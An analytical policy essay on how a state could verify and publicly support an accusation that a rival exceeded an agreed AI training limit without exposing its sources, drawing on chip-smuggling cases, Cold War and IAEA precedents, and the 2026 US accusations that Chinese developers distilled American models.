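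The case revealed a little about AI work in China. Ding had founded a company there to build systems for training large models. In one document, the company mentioned Google's platform of ten thousand chips and claimed, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". This showed what a start-up hoped to build, but not that anyone had built it.

### The chip-smuggling cases

In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) counts about $974 million in chips, servers and payments across four American cases since November 2025. In each case, prosecutors described a front company, false papers and a route through Southeast Asia. A Tampa company posed as an estate agent. In a Houston case, prosecutors say an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that didn't exist.

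The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro Computer. At least $510 million worth of them went to China, according to the Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors say that the night before an official inspection, a broker and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers. They cite a recording of this, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The broker's guilty plea gives sceptics more reason to believe the story than the indictment did, but a co-founder of Super Micro denies the charges.

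In late September 2026, prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, with smuggling servers worth over $300 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), they cited an order for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, a packing list for Malaysia, and an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. None of this evidence would expose a secret source, and outsiders can't tell whether intelligence prompted the investigation.

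These cases provide more evidence of how chips reach China than of what happens to them there. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. The Super Micro servers reportedly went to the technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Prosecutors have not accused anyone in these cases of training a particular model.

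The order for 27 servers gives a rough idea of the scale. If the whole $974 million had bought servers at that price, with eight chips in each, it would have paid for about 28,000 chips. Together, at the speed and utilization used for the example site, they would need about 17 months to pass the agreed limit. (Some of the servers held newer, faster chips, so the real time could be shorter.)

American policy also weakened the message. The Justice Department announced the Houston case on the same day in December 2025 that Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out. The chips in that case included H200s, so a foreign government might reasonably wonder how dangerous the United States considered them.

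### A training run that breaks no law

State A could charge the dealer who smuggled chips to State B's site, but probably not the people who run the site. If State B's citizens train a model in their own country on chips they bought legally, they may not be breaking any of State A's laws. The agreed limit binds governments, and State A can't use its own criminal courts to prosecute a government for breaking a treaty. State A could make such training a crime wherever it happens, but many uncommitted states would object to it punishing foreigners for what they do in their own country.

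To bring charges, State A needs a related crime, such as smuggling, hacking or the theft of trade secrets. The American accusations in 2026 that Chinese developers had copied American models had American companies as alleged victims, but the activity at State B's site may have no such victim.

Prosecutors could still describe the training run in the dealer's indictment as his reason for wanting the chips. But the grand jury would vote on whether he smuggled them, not on whether the run will pass the limit, so the minister shouldn't assume the jurors had approved that passage. If the dealer came to court, he could also ask the judge to remove it as irrelevant.

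The choice of whom to charge can expose a source too. If State A accuses five of the six people who knew the exact schedule, State B will investigate the sixth as a possible source. State B may also respond with charges of its own. In April 2025, Chinese police put three people they said worked for the NSA on a wanted list, accusing them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games.

Even a conviction would prove only part of State A's case. If the dealer admitted delivering 214,000 chips to the site, other governments could accept that number without trusting State A's intelligence service. They would still need evidence of utilization and of a single training run.

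## Letting others check the claim

State A can tell other governments where to look for evidence of what the chips are doing and let them check for themselves. The engineer's report then serves only as a tip and stays secret, and the minister relies on the test results.

Suppose inspectors read the site's job records and find one job on nearly all the chips. The minister thinks the probability of this finding is 0.8 if State B had broken the limit and 0.05 if it hadn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 16. After State A's accusation, she put the probability that State B had broken the limit at 43%. The finding raises it to 92%. For the government that distrusts State A, the probability rises from 22% to 82%. Like the former technician's story, the finding doesn't depend on State A's honesty.

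| Way of checking | What State A exposes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Showing originals to a few trusted people | The source, or clues to it, but only to them | Everyone else has to trust those few |
| Pointing inspectors to a place | That it knows about the place | The accused state can refuse entry or clean up |
| Naming something the public can observe | That it knew where to look | Visible facts rarely show what chips are doing |
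| Making a dated prediction | That it knows a plan | The accused state can change the plan |

State A can make a prediction without warning State B. It writes the prediction down, adds some random characters, and publishes a cryptographic hash of the result, which is a short code that a standard program computes from a text. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text. When State A publishes the text after the event, anyone can run the program and see that the codes match. But State A has to promise to publish the text even if the prediction fails, because otherwise it could post codes for fifty predictions and reveal only the one that came true.

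### Photographs of Cuba in 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane took 928 photographs over Cuba, and analysts found Soviet missile sites in them. Hours before President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, CIA officers showed the photographs to the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. Kent (1972) describes these meetings, including his own with President de Gaulle, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*.

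The leaders checked very little. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, looked at the photographs for a few seconds. De Gaulle told Kennedy's envoy, Dean Acheson, that he didn't need to see them. The French record, Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), shows that he saw them only after saying that France wouldn't object to the blockade. The German and Canadian leaders looked more closely, but an amateur could have mistaken a missile site for a field being cleared for a farm. Kent concluded that only a handful of photo interpreters knew exactly what they were looking at. The leaders believed Kennedy even though the photographs gave them little independent reason to.

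Journalists were harder to convince, and on 23 October most of the British press doubted Kennedy's claim. In Paris, André Fontaine of *Le Monde* had written that American intelligence sometimes made mistakes. Kent admitted to him that neither of them could tell from the pictures that the landscape was Cuban. Fontaine said he was prepared to believe it was, because Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had just complained in a speech about American aircraft over the island. Castro had no reason to help the Americans, so his complaint was better evidence than Kent's word.

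The Americans also lost control of the photographs' release. Kent had cut the place names off his prints and had orders not to let French reporters copy them. But his colleague in London had given pictures to the British press the night before, and one that Kent wasn't allowed to show appeared in a Paris newspaper that morning. If State A briefs several capitals, it should expect the loosest release rules used in any of them to apply, in effect, to all of them.

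On 25 October, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, showed the photographs to the UN Security Council. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, refused to look, because Stevenson had shown the Council questionable photographs before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. Time reported that Stevenson replied that a UN team could settle the matter if Cuba let it in, and offered to direct the team to the sites. A Soviet cable published by the Wilson Center still called the photographs fabricated.

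Three days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles, which ended most of the argument over whether they existed. Castro wouldn't let inspectors in to confirm the removal, so the Americans photographed the missiles on the decks of departing ships. According to the Wilson Center, press reports suggested that the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, doubted that all of them had gone. The earlier photographs also hadn't shown whether nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Acheson told de Gaulle that none were visible, while Kent told him they were very probably there. Decades later, Soviet veterans confirmed that the warheads had been in Cuba.

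### North Korea's missing waste

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 1992, North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990, and let inspectors take samples. A former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the North Koreans didn't know how much the agency could learn from the samples.

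The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times rather than once. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then head of the agency, compared the plutonium and waste that North Korea had declared to two gloves that didn't match. The mismatch meant there should be more of both somewhere. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so inspectors were more likely to find the waste.

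Another government had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about suspicious sites at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear centre. Officials visited two of them in September 1992. One was unrelated to nuclear work. The other looked like a one-storey building holding military equipment, but satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures of a third site showed what looked like a waste store covered with earth and newly planted trees. Its layout resembled a store the IAEA knew from Iraq. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Watchdog Targets North Korea* identified the United States as the source of the pictures.

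North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at the building or the buried store. In February 1993, staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) presented the sampling results and then the satellite pictures to its board in a closed session. The board agreed, without a vote, to call for access. North Korea said the United States had fabricated the intelligence, and announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had also objected to any use of information from a third party. The agency could answer that its own samples had raised the doubts, as the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records. North Korea's complaint would have been much harder to answer if the agency had started from the American pictures.

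On 1 April, the board found that North Korea had broken its agreement with the agency. Refusing access was itself a breach, so the board didn't have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium. In November, Blix told the UN General Assembly that the agency "has not asserted" that North Korea was diverting material for weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Inspectors never got their samples from the two sites, so the agency couldn't establish whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, didn't settle how much plutonium it had in 1992.

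### The Syrian reactor

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. The American government said nothing publicly about the building's purpose until 24 April 2008, when officials released a video with photographs taken inside it during construction. They said the building was a nearly finished reactor of a North Korean type. They had high confidence in that, but low confidence that Syria wanted the reactor for weapons, because they hadn't found a plant for separating the plutonium. They said they had kept quiet for fear of provoking Syria into a war with Israel.

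The photographs must have come from somebody with access to the site or to Syrian files. But the reactor no longer existed, so that source had less left to report. The delay did more harm to the check, because Syria had removed the wreckage and put up a new building on the spot before IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli missiles. The agency considered that unlikely, but Syria didn't let the inspectors return. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, criticized Israel for bombing the building before anyone could inspect it, and the United States for withholding its information.

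The agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Its board then reported Syria to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and the Council took no action. Israel admitted the attack in 2018. In 2025, the agency reported finding uranium particles at a related site, but Syria's purpose remains unproven.

### Trusting an international body with secrets

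Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international body that can keep secrets can ease the conflict between exposing a violation and protecting a source, because it can analyse the intelligence and act on it without publishing it. Until then, scholars had usually valued such bodies for making information public.

Using new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation, Carnegie and Carson found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing fits the North Korean case well. The drop in undeclared facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy alone, because the agency began using much more powerful sampling methods in the same period.

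Sharing intelligence has risks for both sides. The body's staff come from many countries, and any of them could leak it. Few governments own good spy satellites, so those few can influence which violations the body investigates. Carnegie and Carson describe this as subtle leverage. North Korea complained of it in 1993, saying the IAEA ignored its demand to inspect American bases in South Korea. Secrecy can also leave the body's members uninformed. Hibbs (2012) wrote in *Intel Inside* that specialists had been changing the IAEA's inspection system for a decade without explaining the changes to member states.

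A supplier can also pass on false information, knowingly or not. In early 2003, the United States gave the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. The agency showed within weeks that they were forgeries. One letter, dated 2000, bore the signature of a minister who had left office in 1989. The agency could protect other governments from this false claim only because it had the documents themselves. If it had received only a tearline summarizing them, it would have had no signature to check. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence endangers both intelligence agencies and inspectors but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

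### What inspectors could check at the example site

Inspectors at State B's site could count the chips, compare the power logs with the electricity company's bills, and read the records of which jobs ran when. They would also need to test those records, because State B could falsify them. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors take a sample of the registered jobs, rerun them in a data centre that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. State B then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

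In 90 days, 214,000 chips provide about 462 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, reaching the limit takes about 347 million. State B could clear itself by proving that at least 115 million chip-hours, a quarter of the total, went to other work. If the chips could have reached 60% utilization, the limit would take only 231 million, and State B would have to account for half the total. Scher and Thiergart call the need for a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and State B couldn't easily build one during a dispute.

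A training run leaves no physical evidence comparable to North Korea's nuclear waste. The finished model fits on a few disks, and staff can erase the job records in an afternoon. Electricity bills are harder to erase, but they can't replace the job records.

All this assumes that State B admits inspectors. Suppose the minister thinks State B would refuse them with probability 0.9 if it were guilty and 0.6 if it were innocent, since even an innocent state may have military work or company secrets on the same chips. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises her estimate of the probability that State B is guilty only from 43% to 53%.

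State A can make a refusal stronger evidence by removing the reasons an innocent State B might have to refuse. It could propose inspectors from neutral countries, or let State B cover screens unrelated to the disputed job. If an innocent State B would turn down that offer only 20% of the time, a refusal raises the minister's confidence in the claim to 77%. The IAEA tried something similar when it offered to discuss North Korea's security concerns about the two sites.

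### The draft agreement of November 2025

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would not give its technical body its own spies or satellites. Governments would use "national technical means", a treaty term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and send their findings to an office with a duty to protect them. Each member would promise not to interfere with the others' sensors or deliberately hide things from them. The draft's definition of the term also covers cyber and signals capabilities, so it's unclear whether State B could lawfully fix a security flaw in its network that State A was using to watch it.

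Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site based on "credible information". The accused state would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, others could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Both the accused and the accuser would approve the inspectors, who could pass on only information relevant to the agreement. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

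An inspection would need consensus on an executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. If State B were one of them, it could veto an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own council votes to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so an easier rule doesn't guarantee that governments will request inspections.

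The draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. This helps each check the other, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to protect sources and a separate promise to reveal whistleblowers' identities only when strictly necessary. If State B sat on the council, anything State A submitted about the engineer would reach State B. State A would have to send the body a tearline instead, which would give the body less to check.

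## How the United States accused Chinese AI developers in 2026

In 2026, American officials published claims about how Chinese companies had trained particular AI models. This is the closest real case to State A's problem, although the officials mainly accused the companies of copying rather than of building something dangerous.

The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and uses the answers to train a cheaper "student" model to respond in the same way.

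### From company complaints to a government accusation

American companies complained before the US government did. Early in 2025, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of "industrial-scale distillation attacks", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic said it had found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed only about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek.

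The White House added its own accusation on 23 April, a few weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote in a memo that the government "has information indicating" that groups based mainly in China were distilling American models. That information could have come from US spying or from what Anthropic had already published. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

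In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Chinese state media described as close to the world's leading models. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its own model. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates his accusation to June, before K3 came out. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026).

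Commerce Department officials also raised the matter privately that month at meetings in Chengdu, where they told Chinese regulators that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. The exchange became public only in November, when Reuters reported it, citing anonymous officials, in an article carried by NDTV.

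### What the agencies claimed

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of distilling American models since at least late 2024. They listed 12 models for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot, and said which skills each company had wanted to copy.

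The accusation is easier to check because it gives names and lists, and the Moonshot list contains visible errors. It lists one Google model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and as Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which seems out of place in a complaint about "restricted proprietary" abilities because OpenAI releases it free under a licence that lets anyone use it.

The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that it trained V3, one of its main models, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if the total extracted was 10 billion tokens and DeepSeek took all of them, they would equal less than 0.1% of that number.

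A small amount of good data can still matter a lot. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model to make 10,750 training examples, according to the Reuters report. Developers can add such examples late in training, when a model is learning how to reason and respond. But the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, and they did not publish the comparison needed to show that, between a model trained with the American answers and one trained without them.

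The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million "misleading" because it left out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had calculated the figure from 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, and said in its report that it excluded earlier research. Ten billion tokens would have added only $150,000 at $15 per million, a typical price for a strong American model in 2025. The agencies' point makes more sense if they meant the research that American companies had paid for, but they didn't estimate its value.

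The agencies stated the extraction itself as fact, without giving a confidence level, but were more cautious about the Chinese government's role, writing that the extraction took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used ODNI's scale, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%. Awareness also implies much less involvement than control. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies gave no direct evidence for even this limited claim.

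The NSA went further in a press release quoted in PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), saying that advances in Chinese models improve China's military and cyberattack capabilities. That may be true, but a list of copied models doesn't establish it.

### What the advisory reveals about its sources

The agencies didn't say how they knew. Much of the advisory could have come from the American companies, whose logs show when an account was active, what its owner asked and how they paid. For instance, the agencies reported that MiniMax had redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which Anthropic had already described in February.

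Logs are weaker evidence of who sent the requests. Chinese users often reach American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request came from. Lawfare points out that many kinds of customers besides AI companies pay for this service. An American company might therefore trace a suspicious account to a reseller without learning whether the customer was Moonshot or a student.

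Logs also can't show which student model a developer trained with the answers, or how StepFun shared premium subscriptions among its employees. The agencies might have inferred these details from patterns of use, found them in public papers, or had a source inside the companies. Anyone can run GPT-oss-20b on their own computers without OpenAI knowing. If Moonshot did, the agencies must have learned of it from somewhere other than OpenAI's logs.

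Some entries on the DeepSeek list, such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "Writing using CoT drafts", look like labels from a project file. An American analyst may have made them up, but if DeepSeek's staff used them, the company could look for whoever had access to the file. State A could avoid this risk by rewriting such labels in ordinary words.

The agencies revealed some ways to catch distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs they published, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost immediately. A distiller can now avoid the first sign by scheduling idle hours. The agencies also advised companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, which works less well once distillers know to test for it. But many AI and cloud companies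 needed this advice, and a secret version would have reached fewer of them.

### Models that came out too late

The most obvious problem with the advisory is its dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled the 12 listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But they dated R1's release to early 2025, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives the month as January. V3 had come out the month before. Most of the listed American models did not exist when R1 and V3 were released.

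| American models on the DeepSeek list | Released | What they could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023–24 | Any version of R1 or V3 |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano) | February–April 2025 | An updated R1 from May 2025, and later versions of V3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Late May 2025 | Later versions of V3 |
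| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July–September 2025 | Versions of V3 from the second half of 2025 |

DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for later versions, which explains part of the list. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, tested an update called R1-0528 after its release date of 28 May. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, late enough to have learned from any model on the list.

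The sentence can't be right as written, even if it refers to later versions of R1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek can't have finished distilling them by the middle of the year or used them to train even the updated R1. The agencies may have combined records from a longer period under one heading. In that case, DeepSeek could have distilled every model on the list, and only the dates and the reference to R1 would be wrong.

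The claim about Moonshot is possible, though the timing is tight. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. That may have been enough time to add some of Fable's answers at the end of Kimi K3's training.

The DeepSeek dates appear not to have been corrected by early December, and they seem to have drawn little public criticism. SecureWorld repeated the list without questioning it. The mistake may therefore have done little harm so far, but anyone who looks up the release dates can find it. State A's technical reviewer should check the dates as well as look for dangerous details. Here, a phrase such as "R1 and successive versions of V3, from late 2024 to late 2025" might have been accurate and would have exposed no more about the source.

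### How China and the companies replied

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September in a statement that National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates in full. The ministry called the accusation "baseless and without legal basis". It described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said that American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. It accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' profits and a monopoly on computing power. It said it was willing to hold talks between governments on AI risks, but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

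The charge of double standards has some support. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. The agencies listed xAI's Grok among the targeted models.

But the ministry mostly defended distillation in general, which the agencies had already called legitimate. It didn't deny that the companies had used resellers to get around the American ban on Chinese users, and instead called such geographical restrictions unfair. It didn't mention the impossible dates, perhaps because correcting them would have led to questions about what DeepSeek did. The state-run newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had "provided no evidence". The advisory contains many details but almost no records that a reader could examine.

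Moonshot denied building Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations, according to another Reuters report carried by NDTV. The other five companies don't appear to have answered the September accusation publicly. One anonymous source told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organized collection begins. This suggests that some of them were worried about the distinction, but no other source is cited for it.

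### What other governments did

In the spring, the State Department sent a cable asking its diplomats around the world to raise distillation with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. None of those governments seems to have publicly endorsed or rejected the accusation. No foreign agency signed the September advisory, although the NSA, CISA and the FBI often issue cyber warnings with British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies.

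This silence doesn't mean the allies disbelieved the Americans. The alleged victims were American companies, and an ally whose own companies use cheap Chinese models had little reason to join the dispute. The American government also hadn't publicly asked for anything as definite as the expulsions Britain requested after the Skripal poisoning, so no vote or joint measure showed who was persuaded.

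### What public records add

Reuters found better evidence for persuading sceptics in papers that Chinese researchers had published themselves. Its first review covered more than 80 papers and patents linked to the Chinese military, many of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. In one, a military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize sensitive source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. In another, a university close to the weapons industry used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media.

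The second review covered more than 300 documents, including company disclosures and job advertisements. In an April 2025 paper, researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for smaller versions of its Qwen model. This supports the general accusation against one of the six companies, and a foreign ministry can read the paper without having to trust the NSA. But the agencies accused Alibaba of distilling different models, Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025, which the paper can't confirm.

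The documents also don't show that anyone used fraudulent accounts, or that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. Some of the military papers describe shrinking an image-recognition model to fit on a drone, which is also called distillation but need not involve an American model. Reuters found Chinese government policies that encourage distillation for industry, but none that told companies to distil American models. These policies make it more plausible that officials knew of such campaigns, but they don't show that officials knew about any particular one.

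An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

On 30 September, Britain's MI5 issued a related "espionage alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's main spy agency and existed mainly to fund research that would help the agency. The alert didn't mention Z.ai. Bloomberg's reporters linked the company to the institute using a 78-page project report on a Chinese government website, according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*. The project report showed that four of Z.ai's founders had worked on a project partly funded by the institute between 2018 and 2021. The project's aims included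 analysing social media and building a database of "China-related key persons".

MI5 therefore gave reporters a name to search for, and they found a public document that anyone could check. MI5 didn't have to vouch for their conclusions about Z.ai. But it isn't clear what the founders knew about the institute, and the Chinese embassy in London called MI5's claims baseless. The project ended years before the alleged distillation, so it provides no evidence about how Z.ai trained its recent models.

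### The House report

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on the use of Chinese models in the United States. The committees were mainly concerned about dependence on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The two Republican chairmen made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

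The report repeats the distillation accusation but shouldn't count as a separate source for it. The committees drew on the September advisory, received classified briefings and consulted leading American AI developers. If the agencies also relied on those developers' logs, all three accusations could be based on the same records. The chairmen also used stronger language than the agencies, writing in their foreword that China was using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap and that its developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

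The committees put some material in a classified annex, which might contain the evidence missing from the advisory. But a foreign government that sees only the annex's title in the table of contents can't give it much weight.

Unlike the advisory, the House report gives specific evidence of danger. The chairmen wrote that an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could, without human help, build complete tools for breaking into computers. They compared its skill to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. They also said that NIST had called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for such work. Other governments can download the model and test its abilities themselves. The tests wouldn't show whether Zhipu got the ability by distilling American models, but that may not matter to a government worried about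 attacks on its banks.

In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) called the committees' warnings about hidden risks to companies that use Chinese models "a bit handwavy". He thought the greater danger was that American developers would lose to cheaper competitors.

### How far the case applies to State A

Foreign governments could easily suspect a commercial motive. According to figures Uren cites from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models, 60% of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A ban on Chinese models would help the companies whose complaints started the dispute. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in the spring that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect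 distillation and feared losing customers to cheap imitations. State A would face the same suspicion if its AI companies competed with State B's.

There was also no agreed rule against what the Chinese companies had allegedly done. Distillation is generally legal, though using it to build a competing model can break an American company's terms of use. China could therefore answer that everyone does it, a defense State B couldn't easily use if it exceeded a limit it had accepted.

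The Americans had better access to evidence than State A would have. The alleged copying passed through American companies' computers, so the companies could record it without a spy in China. State A would need records of what State B's chips are doing, and those are in State B's own building. The American companies could have let a few allied experts examine a sample of the accounts, with other customers' details removed, but there is no public sign that they did.

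If State B is trying to build a model that is good at hacking, its developers may be collecting answers about hacking from State A's models. State A could ask its companies to search their logs for accounts that do this and show the results to allies. The results could support the engineer's claim about the hacking test without anyone mentioning the engineer, but they wouldn't prove that the training run had passed the limit.
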